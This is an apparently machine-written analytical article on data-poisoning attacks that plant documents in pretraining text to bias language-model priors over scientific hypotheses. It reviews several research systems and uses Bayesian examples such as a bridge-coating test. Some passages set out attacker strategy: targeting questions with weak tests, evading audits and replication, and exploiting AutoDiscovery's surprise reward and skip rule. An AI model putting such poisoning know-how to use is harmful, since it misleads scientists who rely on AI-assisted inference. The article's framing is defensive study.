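# Poisoning the text that gives AI systems their prior beliefs about scientific hypotheses

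## How a body of text becomes a prior over hypotheses

A prior is the probability that a person or program gives to a hypothesis before considering a particular set of data. Statisticians have usually set priors by convention, from earlier studies or by consulting experts. In recent years, some researchers have taken them from large language models, which are programs that learn to predict text from very large collections of documents. Such a learned prior depends on what those documents contain. Someone could therefore raise the prior of a chosen hypothesis by putting documents where model developers will collect them, without running or altering an experiment. Tampering with training data to change what a model learns is called data poisoning.

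No published experiment has yet traced a planted document through training to a changed conclusion about a scientific hypothesis. Evidence exists for separate steps in this process, which begins with text becoming a prior.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis h after seeing data D (the posterior) is proportional to the product of two numbers. One is the prior, P(h). The other is the likelihood, P(D|h), which is the probability of observing those data if h is true. For two rival hypotheses the constant of proportionality drops out, which leaves the odds form:

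P(h₁|D) / P(h₂|D) = [P(h₁) / P(h₂)] × [P(D|h₁) / P(D|h₂)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the Bayes factor, the ratio of the two likelihoods.

The Number Game, a textbook exercise in learning concepts from examples, illustrates this. A player sees a few numbers between 1 and 100 that belong to a hidden concept and has to work out the concept. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, modelled the game by assuming that the examples are drawn at random from the concept's members, with a small allowance for noise. Suppose the player sees 16. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 and seven powers of two (counting 1), so if we ignore the noise, the likelihood of seeing 16 is 1/50 under "even numbers" and 1/7 under "powers of two", which gives a Bayes factor of about 7 in favour of powers of two. If the player initially thought "even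 numbers" four times as probable, the posterior odds favour powers of two by a little less than 2 to 1.

If the prior odds for "even numbers" are multiplied by five, from 4 to 1 to 20 to 1, and nothing else changes, the same observation leaves "even numbers" ahead by almost 3 to 1. This reverses the conclusion, even though 16 fits each concept exactly as well as before. After four examples (16, 8, 2 and 64), the Bayes factor has grown to about 2,600, and the altered prior no longer changes the conclusion. Tampering with a prior matters most when there are few data or when the data fit the rival hypotheses about equally well.

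### Text probability and why it is not the likelihood

Pretraining is the long first stage of building a language model. The developer gathers web pages, books, papers and computer code, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that, at each point in this text, the model gives more probability to the next token (a word or part of one). The result is a base model, which most developers then tune to follow instructions.

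A base model can give a probability to any string of words. It multiplies together the probability of each token given the tokens before it, and the product is the string's text probability. For a sentence that begins "The main cause of stomach ulcers is", a model trained on medical writing from 1970 would give higher probability to endings about acid or stress, while one trained on present-day writing would give higher probability to endings about bacteria or painkillers. Text probability depends on what people have written, which often matches the evidence but need not.

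Because the token probabilities multiply, changing the probability of one word changes the probability of the whole sentence. If planted documents raised the probability of one decisive word from 1% to 10% and left the other words' probabilities unchanged, the text probability of the sentence would rise tenfold.

The word "likelihood" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Machine-learning researchers routinely use it for the probability of a text under a model, while in Bayes' rule it means the probability of the experimental data under the hypothesis. When a system uses a language model to judge the statement of a hypothesis before looking at data, the model's "likelihood" of that statement serves as the prior. In Ellis's work, for example, the prior "scores the log likelihood of each concept", and the Bayesian likelihood is calculated separately.

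Work on human language comprehension also separates the prior from the likelihood. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) models how a reader recovers the sentence a speaker meant from the faulty one they uttered. Language models supply the prior probability of each intended sentence, but not the likelihood, which is the chance that someone who meant one sentence would produce the other, because they have no direct way to estimate it. Text probability also differs from a posterior. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) defines a phrase probability as the probability that the phrase follows the prompt, and compares it with an independently computed reference posterior. In one of its records, the prompt contained two literal cues for one answer, while the reference calculation combined five pieces of evidence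 with a prior.

### What the attacker can touch

The attacker considered here can only publish text, such as web pages, forum posts, code repositories and articles, and wait for a developer to collect it for pretraining. The attacker cannot alter the experimental data, the program that computes the likelihood, the training code or the finished model. The attacker also cannot delete what others have written or write into the system's prompt while it runs.

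An attacker in this position is weaker than an insider but still awkward to defend against. Every system built on the same language model inherits the same learned prior, and anyone who later inspects the experiment will find nothing wrong with it.

The most familiar aim in the poisoning literature is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger phrase is present. An attacker who wants to bias a prior instead needs a belief shift, a lasting change, without any trigger, in which of two rival statements the model treats as more probable. Finding out how many documents this takes requires training experiments.

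Accidental contamination can have the same effect as a deliberate attack, because the prior depends on the text and not on why it was written. A retracted paper may stay online in dozens of copies, a press release may overstate a result, or a joke may be copied without its context. Such accidents scatter over many hypotheses and wordings, whereas an attacker can concentrate on one hypothesis, choose the phrasing and time the publication. A defender who looks for coordination may therefore catch a campaign but miss accidental contamination.

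(Machine-learning researchers also use "contamination" for a different problem, test questions that leak into training text. Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, wrote new problems for his experiments to avoid it, and warned others not to reuse them on any model whose training text postdates the paper's release on 21 April 2025. He took it as likely that a public paper would end up in future training text, which is also what the attacker relies on.)

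### Scoring a hypothesis by its text probability

The most direct way to get a learned prior is to write the hypothesis down and let a language model score the sentence. Ellis did this for the Number Game. A concept C is a phrase in English, such as "square numbers", and its posterior follows from

p(C|X₁, …, X_K) ∝ p(C) × p(X₁|C) × … × p(X_K|C)

where the X's are the example numbers. The system works in steps. Codex, a language model trained on code, reads the examples and proposes up to a hundred candidate concepts. After removing duplicates, the system computes p(C) for each candidate from its text probability under CodeGen 350M, a small open-source model. Codex translates the phrase into a Python program, which lists the members of the concept, and the likelihood follows by counting. Prior times likelihood, rescaled so that the weights of all the candidates sum to one, gives each concept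 its weight.

In this design, if planted text multiplies one candidate's text probability by ten relative to its rivals, that candidate's prior odds rise tenfold. Its posterior odds also rise tenfold, whatever the data, because the likelihood depends on a count of numbers and doesn't change. The boost has no effect unless the candidate is in the pool. The pool is small and a different language model fills it, so the planted text may have to reach both models.

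The scored prior also depends on how a hypothesis is worded, which is odd for a belief. Ellis found that it matched human judgments fairly well in the Number Game but was very sensitive to syntax in a harder test, which used 112 logical concepts about coloured shapes. Many of these concepts can be phrased in several ways, and he could not make the raw text probability follow meaning instead of form. A version he tuned on human judgments did much better and explained 81% of the variance in people's responses. This version passes each phrase through a pretrained sentence encoder and learns a weight for each of the encoder's 384 features.

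An untuned text probability is a prior over sentences more than over claims, so two paraphrases of one hypothesis can start with quite different priors. This can hinder or help an attacker. Planted documents might raise the probability of one wording more than its paraphrases, in which case success depends on guessing how the system will phrase the hypothesis. But a rival hypothesis could also be at a disadvantage merely because its usual wording is rare. Ellis tested number rules and shape categories, not scientific hypotheses, so his figures are not an estimate of how a prior over, say, disease mechanisms would behave.

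### Sampling hypotheses and never scoring them

Many commercial models do not provide text probabilities, but a system can still obtain a prior by asking the model for hypotheses repeatedly. Hypotheses to which the model assigns high probability will appear often, so the system can use their frequencies as the prior.

Zhang, Lian and Li (2026), in *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, built a system on this principle. The system keeps ten hypotheses at a time, called particles, each a short text that describes a rule or a formula. A language model writes the first ten from a neutral instruction and a small batch of data, using different randomness settings. The paper describes the pretraining distribution as "an implicit, informative prior that we never score pointwise". Strictly, these first hypotheses are not draws from a prior, since the model has already seen some data, and the paper uses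 the term "informed samples".

The system then improves the particles with a variant of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for drawing samples from a posterior. At each step the language model proposes a revision h′ of the current hypothesis h. The textbook rule accepts the revision with probability

min(1, [P(D|h′) / P(D|h)] × [P(h′) / P(h)] × [q(h|h′) / q(h′|h)])

where q(h′|h) is the chance of proposing h′ when the current hypothesis is h. Zhang and colleagues keep only the ratio of likelihoods. They drop the prior ratio and the proposal ratio because they cannot compute either from a model that only returns text. They acknowledge that the resulting algorithm aims at something close to the posterior and not exactly at it.

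The prior still influences the results through how often the model proposes each hypothesis. If the model ignored the current hypothesis and drew each revision straight from its prior, the prior ratio and the proposal ratio would cancel exactly, and the shortened acceptance rule, which contains no prior, would be correct. The real proposals depend on the current hypothesis, so the cancellation is only approximate. Because the prior enters only through the proposals, planted text could change whether a hypothesis ever comes up, but not its weight in the acceptance rule.

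Data can single out a correct hypothesis among many wrong ones, but only if the pool contains it. In one benchmark, the system had to discover that a list of four integers belonged to a class if the sum of its digits was even. Five independent runs of an older method, combined by simple vote, averaged 67.2% accuracy because runs with a wrong rule outvoted runs with the right one. A version of the new system that weights particles by their fit to the data reached 100% every time. All seven benchmarks were small and synthetic and used one language model, so the result shows that the mechanism works but provides little evidence of how strong it is in real science.

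The prior and the likelihood are also less separate here than in Ellis's system, because the language model itself applies each hypothesis to the inputs to make predictions, and the likelihood measures the error of those predictions. Planted text that changed how the model applies a hypothesis could make that hypothesis appear to fit better or worse than it does. An attack can affect the prior alone only if something other than the tampered model computes the likelihood.

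Domke's system meets that condition. It takes a plain-language description of a problem and has a language model write many small statistical programs for it. A conventional inference engine then fits each program to the data. The formula for the posterior includes the language model's prior over programs, but sampling the programs from that prior cancels it out of the weights. Each sampled program is weighted only by its marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data under the program averaged over its unknown parameters. *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* (2026) restates this cancellation and mentions an objection to treating such a distribution as a prior, which is that a language model may express some hypotheses in many forms and so inflate their share of the samples. Training text that stated one claim in many forms might have the same effect.

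Domke's results show that a single sample can change a prediction substantially. In a toy problem about rain on 22 successive days, the language model wrote 1,024 programs, of which 960 ran. A flat average of these put the chance of rain on the next day at 0.573. When the programs were weighted by how well they explained the data, one that tracked weather over several days dominated, and the estimate rose to 0.793. If a decisive program has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in each draw, 1,024 draws will miss it about 36% of the time. If tampering cut that chance to one in ten thousand, they would miss it about 90% of the time, and no amount of data can give weight to a program that was never drawn. Domke, who was not considering an attacker, concludes that the language model's prior should be broad and must not give a vanishing probability to programs that would explain the data very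 well.

### Asking the model what it believes

A third way to get a prior is to ask the model directly. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) does this in a system that explores datasets without a research question from a human. The system proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs code to test it, and uses the outcome to decide what to investigate next. Of the designs described here, it is closest to how scientists work. The evaluation covered 21 real datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses for each.

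Before the test, the system asks the language model GPT-4o thirty times, with some randomness, whether the hypothesis is true or false. It turns the number of "true" answers, k, into a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability, with parameters 1 + k and 31 − k. The mean of this distribution is (1 + k)/32. After the test, the system shows the model the results, asks thirty more times and adds the new counts to the old ones. If the second round gives k′ "true" answers, the posterior mean is (1 + k + k′)/62.

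The system uses the distance between prior and posterior to measure surprise, rather than reporting the posterior as its conclusion about whether the hypothesis is true. It does this on the reasoning that surprising results are more likely to be discoveries. In the 2025 version, a result counts as surprising only if the mean crosses 0.5. A tree search then allocates more of its budget to branches that have produced surprises.

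Planted text that supports a true hypothesis can therefore make the search less likely to pursue it. Take a true hypothesis that the model initially rates as unlikely, with 6 "true" answers out of 30 and a prior mean of 0.22. After an experiment supports the hypothesis, the model answers "true" 27 times and the posterior mean is 0.55. The mean has crossed 0.5, so the system records a surprise. Now suppose planted documents had argued for the hypothesis, so that the first round gave 18 "true" answers and a prior mean of 0.59. The same experiment moves the mean to 0.74. Because the mean was already above 0.5, the system records no surprise, the reward is zero, and the search has less reason to continue in that direction.

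The effect is reversed for a false hypothesis. If the system answers "true" 6 times before the test and 2 times after it, the mean falls from 0.22 to 0.15, and the result does not count as surprising. If planted text raises the first count to 24, the mean falls from 0.78 to 0.44, and the system treats the refutation of a claim that few people held as a discovery worth following up. An attacker would not need to leave the system with a false belief in order to waste a laboratory's search budget or steer it away from a subject.

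This scheme also gives the prior as much weight as the evidence. Each round contributes thirty answers, so a model that answers "false" every time before the test can reach a posterior mean of at most 0.5, even if it answers "true" every time afterwards. In February 2026 Agarwal and colleagues added an adjustable weight on the evidence, among other changes. They replaced the true-or-false question with five options from "definitely false" to "definitely true", because a model that leans moderately towards a statement will answer "true" too often and so look more certain than it is. They also let it answer "cannot comment", which separates ignorance from balanced evidence. They made the reward continuous, so the 0.5 threshold in the examples above no longer applies, though a shifted prior still changes the size of the surprise.

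A small experiment in the same update is relevant to tampering. GPT-4o gave a prior mean of 0.96 to the statement that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. The researchers then showed it 25 supporting and 25 contradicting facts. When the model combined the prior and the evidence itself, its estimate fell to 0.51, as if it had no prior. The explicit Bayesian calculation gave 0.74. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a reason to do the calculation outside the model, which is statistically sound but carries a security risk, because a system that preserves its prior will also preserve a planted one. However, the experiment tested only one hypothesis and used artificial evidence.

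Some systems elicit numbers instead of verdicts, such as the centre and width of a bell curve for the strength of an effect. The widths may be too narrow even without tampering. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), an audit of such priors in small-sample regression, cites a finding by Hobor and colleagues that 95% intervals obtained from eleven language models contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. A prior that is too narrow takes more data to move, so if planted text has shifted its centre, the error will last longer.

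### When the prior stands still

AutoDiscovery takes its prior for each hypothesis from the model's fixed parameters, so the prior doesn't reflect results from earlier in the search. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) examined how this makes a finding count as a surprise even when it follows from an earlier one. Human experts confirmed the problem on a small scale, judging that earlier results already bore on 13 of 44 supposedly surprising hypotheses in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

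The remedy was to show the model the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and their results before asking for its prior. In runs of 200 hypotheses, the fixed prior produced about 85 surprises on average. The updated prior reduced that number by about 32 (37%), after counting the new surprises that appeared where the earlier evidence pointed the wrong way. Using the updated prior as the search reward did not by itself yield more discoveries. The search found about 31% more surprises, by the stricter measure, once the system also removed near-duplicates, preferred hypotheses unlike those already tested, and skipped any whose prior moved by more than 0.2 after the model saw earlier results.

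Updated priors should weaken an attack, because real results from the same dataset now compete with whatever the training text contained. But the new search favors unfamiliar hypotheses, for which the system has little relevant evidence and must rely on its parameters again. An attacker could also exploit the rule that skips a hypothesis when its prior moves by more than 0.2. If planted text pushes the original prior that far from what earlier results suggest, the system skips the hypothesis without testing it. Both weaknesses are inferred from the design, since the experiments did not include an attacker. The paper lists dependence on prompts, sampling and calibration among the limits of its elicited beliefs.

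### Designs that take no prior from text

Several recent systems use a language model to invent hypotheses but not to estimate how probable they are. In *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), the prior of a rule is inversely proportional to the number of words in it. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) also favour short descriptions in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*. Ellis is a co-author of that paper, so his group has moved away from the scored prior of 2023. The likelihood in the 2026 system normally comes from running a Python program. In one task, a shopping assistant that asks customers questions, no program could compute the likelihood, so a language model supplied it, which would expose that estimate to planted text.

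Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, go further and give every family of equations in the pool the same prior weight. A numerical engine then carries out the inference. Planted text can therefore affect only what the language model proposes, but it can still do harm there, because inference over a pool cannot recover an equation that is missing from it. On three of their four benchmarks, the researchers also hid the variable names and task description to see whether the system could discover laws from the numbers. This incidentally removes most of what an attacker could target. Documents that promote a particular theory of enzyme inhibition, for example, can have little influence when the model sees only anonymous columns, but the model's genuine knowledge of enzymes also goes unused.

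So far, few systems that automate research use explicit priors. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) observes that current AI-scientist systems typically judge hypotheses by task-specific rules of thumb or experimental scores, and do not maintain probabilities over competing hypotheses. Planted text can still influence what these systems propose and how they interpret results, but they have no prior in the strict sense for it to alter. Systems designed around Bayesian reasoning are more exposed. One example is the proposed Scientist AI, whose safety case would rest partly on that reasoning.

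## Why a tampered prior leaves the fit to data unchanged

In a system with an explicit prior, Bayes' rule alone determines how tampering with the prior affects the conclusions. Tampering can change them a great deal without changing how well each hypothesis fits the observations.

### What happens to the odds

Suppose planted documents multiply the prior odds for h₁ over h₂ by a factor k. If P stands for the clean system's probabilities and P′ for the tampered system's, then

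P′(h₁) / P′(h₂) = k × P(h₁) / P(h₂)

The likelihood P(D|h₁) does not depend on how probable anyone thought h₁ beforehand, so it keeps its value, and so does P(D|h₂). Putting the new prior odds into Bayes' rule gives

P′(h₁|D) / P′(h₂|D) = k × [P(h₁) / P(h₂)] × [P(D|h₁) / P(D|h₂)] = k × P(h₁|D) / P(h₂|D)

The posterior odds change by the same factor k, whatever the data are. If the system also considers hypotheses that the planted text neither favours nor disfavours, the text does not change the odds among them.

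The tampering changes middling probabilities more than those near 0 or 1. If the clean system ends with probability p for h₁, the tampered one ends with kp / (1 + (k − 1)p). With k = 9, a clean posterior of 0.25 becomes 0.75, but 0.001 becomes only 0.009 and 0.999 becomes 0.9999.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, Hanti Lin describes preserving certain ratios as the essence of Bayesian updating. Someone who is twice as confident in one possibility as in another, and then learns something equally compatible with both, should remain twice as confident. This is reasonable if the original ratio was, but the rule also preserves a ratio set by an attacker.

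In a system that samples hypotheses instead of scoring them, planted text can also keep a rival from coming up at all.

### A coating with one year of tests

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a new coating for steel bridges will last. Under H1 it lasts for decades, and under H2 it fails after ten years. The coating has been tested for only one year, and the readings had probability 0.010 under H1 and 0.012 under H2. Both probabilities are small because any detailed set of readings is improbable. The Bayes factor is 1.2 in favour of H2, which is very weak evidence.

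If the system starts with even priors, the posterior probability of H2 is 0.012 / (0.010 + 0.012) = 0.545. Now suppose that planted articles praising the coating's durability have made the prior odds 9 to 1 for H1. The posterior probability of H2 becomes

(0.1 × 0.012) / (0.9 × 0.010 + 0.1 × 0.012) = 0.0012 / 0.0102 = 0.118

The system previously rated failure as slightly more likely, but now gives odds of 7.5 to 1 that the coating will last. The readings are the same, and they still favour H2 by a factor of 1.2.

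### Three meanings of "fit"

Whether the tampering has changed the system's fit to the data depends on which of three things "fit" means: the likelihood of each hypothesis, the probability that the system as a whole gave to the data, or the accuracy of its predictions. To compare them, suppose a new specimen has a 97% chance of passing a one-year test under H1 and a 96% chance under H2, but a 5% chance of failing within fifteen years under H1 and a 95% chance under H2.

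| | Even prior | Prior 9 to 1 for H1 |
|---|---|---|
| P(D\|H1) | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| P(D\|H2) | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| P(D), over both hypotheses | 0.0110 | 0.0102 |
| Posterior probability of H2 | 0.545 | 0.118 |
| Predicted chance of passing another one-year test | 96.5% | 96.9% |
| Predicted chance of failure within fifteen years | 54% | 16% |

Tampering with the prior does not change the likelihoods, so an auditor who recomputed them from the raw readings would get the same numbers either way.

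The prior predictive probability of the data, P(D), does change, because it is the sum of P(h)P(D|h) over all the hypotheses and so depends on the prior. In the example it falls from 0.0110 to 0.0102, a drop of about 7%. Statisticians usually measure such changes on a logarithmic scale. With natural logarithms, the drop is ln(0.0110/0.0102), or about 0.08 nats, where one nat is a factor of about 2.72 in probability.

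It could not have been much larger. P(D) is a weighted average of the likelihoods, so with two hypotheses it always lies between them. Even if the planted text had made the system certain of H1, P(D) would have fallen only to 0.010, a loss of 0.095 nats. Some algebra shows what governs the size of the change:

P′(D) / P(D) = [1 + (k − 1) P(h₁|D)] / [1 + (k − 1) P(h₁)]

If the data have barely moved the clean system's probability for h₁, the top and bottom of this fraction are almost equal and P(D) stays almost constant. Tests for conflict between a prior and the data look for observations that the prior made surprising, so they have little to detect in these cases. These are also the cases in which the posterior depends most on the prior.

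Tampering can also raise P(D). If the attacker had promoted H2 at 9 to 1, P(D) would have been 0.0118, and anyone judging the system by how well it predicted the first year's data would have rated the tampered version above the clean one.

A tampered prior changes some predictions much more than others. The forecast for another one-year test moves by less than half a percentage point, because both hypotheses predict nearly the same result, while the fifteen-year forecast moves by 38 points. Benchmark scores can therefore stay almost unchanged after poisoning if the benchmark consists of questions on which the rival hypotheses make similar predictions.

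### Hypotheses made of several parts

The likelihoods stay fixed only for hypotheses that give a definite probability to every possible observation. Many scientific hypotheses cover several mechanisms, and their likelihood is an average over those mechanisms, weighted by how probable each one is if the hypothesis is true. Those weights are themselves a prior, so planted text can alter them and thereby change the likelihood.

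Suppose H2 covers two ways for the coating to fail, slow seepage of water and embrittlement by sunlight. The first year's readings have probability 0.018 under seepage and 0.006 under embrittlement. With equal weights, their probability under H2 is the average, 0.012, as before. If planted documents lead the model to attribute nine tenths of such failures to embrittlement, that probability falls to 0.1 × 0.018 + 0.9 × 0.006 = 0.0072. The data now seem to favour H1, although the readings and the overall prior odds between H1 and H2 are unchanged.

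In an example from Nielsen and Stewart's *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, two polling experts consider an election with four candidates, two from each party. One expert gives the first party a 5/12 probability of winning and the other gives it 7/12. After both learn who won each primary, the first expert's probability falls to 1/3 and the second's rises to 2/3, so the same news widens their disagreement. They agree completely on what the news implies for each candidate, but they disagree about which of the first party's two candidates is stronger, and so about whether the news is good for that party.

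Domke's system is open to the same effect, because the language model also writes each program's assumptions about its unknown parameters. An auditor who wants likelihoods that planted text cannot have affected must compute them for hypotheses that fully specify their predictions.

### How many observations undo the tampering

More data can reduce the effect of a tampered prior. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) sets out the calculation in its analysis of how quickly a Bayesian system comes to favour the true theory. It tracks the logarithm of the ratio between the true theory's posterior and a rival's. Before any data, this equals the logarithm of the prior ratio. Each observation then adds an independent amount, the log Bayes factor, whose expected value when the true theory generates the data is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between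 the two theories.

Tampering against the true theory lowers the starting point by ln(k) and leaves the later steps alone. The average number of observations needed to make up the loss is therefore

n ≈ ln(k) / (expected log Bayes factor per observation)

Suppose H2 is true and each further coating test yields an average of 0.05 nats of evidence for it, a Bayes factor of about 1.05. Since ln(9) is about 2.2, it takes 44 such tests to offset the planted text.

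Here, 44 observations "offset" the tampering in the sense that they bring the tampered system to the position the clean system held 44 observations earlier. The tampered system's odds remain nine times too favourable to H1 however many observations both systems receive. Starting from the first year's results, the clean system would need about 56 more tests on average to reach 95% confidence in H2, and the tampered one would need about 100, by which time the clean system would be at 99.4%. The difference in probability shrinks towards zero as both approach certainty, so in this setting the tampering amounts to a delay.

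The length of the delay depends far more on the quality of the tests than on the strength of the tampering:

| Factor k on the prior odds | 0.5 nats per observation | 0.05 nats | 0.005 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 44 | 440 |
| 100 | 10 | 93 | 922 |
| 1,000 | 14 | 139 | 1,382 |

Raising k from 9 to 1,000 roughly triples the delay, while making each observation a tenth as informative makes the delay ten times as long. An attacker therefore gains more by choosing a question for which the available tests are weak than by planting more text.

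The formula gives an average, and results from weak tests vary widely. Suppose each test is a measurement with normally distributed error, and the values expected under H1 and H2 differ by about a third of a standard deviation, so that each measurement yields 0.05 nats on average. After 44 measurements, there is still about a one-in-seven chance that the new data favour H1, the false hypothesis. It takes about 186 measurements to have a 95% chance of offsetting the full factor of 9.

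The convergence result of Bengio and colleagues requires that the true theory have a prior above zero, that the theories make different predictions, and that the observations be independent draws from one fixed distribution. Real experiments often break the last condition, since scientists choose each test in light of earlier ones. For that case, Bengio and colleagues repeat a weaker guarantee from earlier work. For any δ, there is at least a 1 − δ chance that the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. With δ = 0.05, the guaranteed floor for H2 is 0.025 under the even prior and 0.005 under the tampered one. The floor is proportional to the prior and does not rise with more data.

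### When no amount of data is enough

If each possible first-year result has the same probability under H1 as under H2, the expected log Bayes factor is zero and the formula has no finite answer. The odds would stay at 9 to 1 however many more one-year tests were run.

A tampered prior leaves the fit to data unchanged whenever the hypotheses differ only about something that no one is measuring. In a case described by Bengio and colleagues, one theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the recording process will register harm. As long as the recorder works, the two theories predict the same records, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. The observations distinguish the theories only when the recorder fails, and then they favour the theory about the records.

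Most practical questions lie between these extremes, because the data determine some quantities and leave others open. Statisticians call such models partially identified. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) divides the unknowns of such a model into a part φ, which the data inform, and a part λ. For any dataset, the posterior distribution of λ given φ is the same as its prior distribution given φ. In the coating example, φ might be the rate of wear in the first year and λ the behaviour after the tenth. However precisely tests measure the first-year wear, the system's beliefs about how a coating with a given rate of wear behaves after the tenth year will still come from its training text.

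The data may still help indirectly, since some values of φ can rule out some values of λ. A coating that loses a fifth of its thickness in the first year will not last for decades, whatever the training text contains. But this only narrows the range of possible answers. In econometrics, *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) describes how the posterior concentrates on the set of values that the data allow, while its shape within that set can depend on the prior even with unlimited data.

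The same work suggests a way to limit the damage, because one can estimate the set without putting a prior on the quantity that the data do not determine. For the coating, an honest report could give a range, such as "between 12 and 60 years", instead of a single best guess. A planted document would have much less influence on that range than on a point estimate within it. The range is a less useful answer, though, because an engineer choosing a coating will still need some view of which part of it is more likely.

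The posterior also cannot converge on the truth when none of the hypotheses is true. Bengio and colleagues note that it then settles on whichever candidates are closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured on the data being collected. If the coating will fail after six years, one-year tests will favour whichever of H1 and H2 better matches the first year, which could be H1.

### Theorems on the merging of opinions

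In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the classical result on whether shared evidence brings Bayesians into agreement. They considered two people who assign different probabilities, P and Q, to the same endless sequence of observations. *Merging and testing opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) gives a compact statement of the theorem, which has two conditions.

- Both P and Q are countably additive, which means that the probability of a countable collection of mutually exclusive events equals the sum of their separate probabilities.
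- Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, which means that any event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q.

Under these conditions, the largest difference between the two people's probabilities for any future event, given the observations so far, shrinks to zero. In symbols,

sup over E of |P(E|x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(E|x₁, …, xₙ)| → 0

with probability one according to Q. If each is absolutely continuous with respect to the other, the same holds according to P.

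Pomatto and colleagues add that absolute continuity is essentially necessary as well as sufficient, and that merging can fail for probabilities that are only finitely additive. That failure seldom matters for software, which usually works with explicit formulas and a finite list of hypotheses. Absolute continuity distinguishes a lowered prior from a missing one. If the observations are independent and identically distributed once some parameter is known, absolute continuity for P and Q reduces to the same condition on their priors over that parameter. Blackwell and Dubins credit this point to Leonard Savage on a page of their original paper, which *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (Parmigiani, 2012) reproduces. Multiplying prior odds by 9, or by a billion, satisfies the condition, but reducing a hypothesis's prior to exactly zero, or never generating the hypothesis,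 violates it.

A clean and a tampered version of the coating system therefore meet the conditions, and their forecasts will merge, but only for future observations in the sequence. If the sequence consists of one-year tests that cannot separate H1 from H2, the two systems give the same forecasts for all future tests from the start and continue to give different forecasts for the tenth year. Nielsen and Stewart's version of the theorem states the missing requirement explicitly. The evidence must be not only shared and increasing but also complete, meaning that it eventually settles every question of interest, and one-year tests do not settle questions about a ten-year failure.

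Philosophers have long objected that the theorem describes only what Bayesians expect. Clark Glymour wrote that a related convergence theorem shows that rational Bayesians are certain they will reach the truth, which is weaker than showing that they will. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) makes a similar point about Blackwell and Dubins's result, which under its Bayesian reading concerns only a Bayesian's own beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology* describes Gordon Belot's complaint that such theorems require a kind of arrogance, because they require people to be fully confident that they will eventually succeed. A tampered system is just as confident of reaching the truth as a clean one, so its confidence is no evidence that its prior is sound.

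The objection has less force for a finite list of hypotheses. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from a project that teaches computational economics, explains that Q can be the process that generates the data. If the list includes the true process and the prior gives it any positive probability, absolute continuity holds and the system's forecasts merge with the truth. The tampered coating system, which gives the true H2 a prior of 0.1, would meet this condition if its tests could reveal the failure.

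The theorem sets no limit on how long merging takes. QuantEcon simulated two observers of a coin whose bias neither knows, a sceptic who initially expects heads 11% of the time and an optimist who expects 89%. The simulation ran 80 sequences of flips, each with a bias drawn from the sceptic's prior, and measured the distance between the two observers' forecasts of all future flips on a scale from 0 to 1. The average distance was still 0.489 after 500 flips and 0.299 after 2,000. Merging was slowest for coins that almost never land heads, because the optimist's prior assigns them very little probability.

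In the same model, the two observers come to agree on the next observation much sooner than on the whole future. On one path with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, the distance over the whole future was 0.23 after 600 flips, but by the lecture's formula, their probabilities for heads on the next flip differed by only about 0.01. Someone who compared only their next-flip forecasts would have concluded that the priors no longer mattered.

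Blackwell and Dubins also caution, on the page that Parmigiani reproduces, that forecasts merge only when they take past observations into account. Forecasts of the distant future made without looking at the data can differ forever. Their example is two people who assign different probabilities to which of two biased coins is in use. The early version of AutoDiscovery comes close to this case because its priors ignore earlier results, so evidence on one hypothesis does not correct a planted belief about the next.

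### How falsified data differ

An attacker could instead falsify the coating tests. With an even prior, the forged results would need a Bayes factor of 7.5 in favour of H1 to produce the same posterior odds. The true results have a Bayes factor of 1.2 in favour of H2. Either attack multiplies the posterior odds of H1 by 9 and takes an average of 44 honest observations to offset.

Forging data, unlike tampering with the prior, changes the likelihoods. Someone can compare the forged readings with instrument logs, examine them for implausible patterns or repeat the tests. A forger must also keep the readings within what the tests can plausibly produce. With the normally distributed measurements described earlier, turning the evidence to 7.5 to 1 for H1 by forging a single reading would require a value more than six standard deviations from what H1 predicts. Spreading the change over 44 readings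 would be subtler, since each would shift by only about a sixth of a standard deviation, but the forger would need access to all of them.

A tampered prior leaves none of the traces that forged data can leave. Repeating the tests does not help, because an independent laboratory that analysed its results with the same language model would reach the same wrong answer and seem to confirm it. However, an analyst can remove the effect of the tampering by redoing the calculation with a different prior, which would not remove the effect of forged data.

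This suggests that a system should report Bayes factors or likelihoods alongside its posterior. A reader would then see that the coating tests favour H2 by 1.2 to 1 and that the 7.5 to 1 in favour of H1 comes entirely from the prior. This remedy is limited because a Bayes factor for a broad hypothesis can contain planted assumptions about its parts, and a ratio of 1.2 gives an engineer almost no guidance. Anyone who must act on such weak evidence needs a prior, and may well ask a language model for one.

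### The objection that science has enough data

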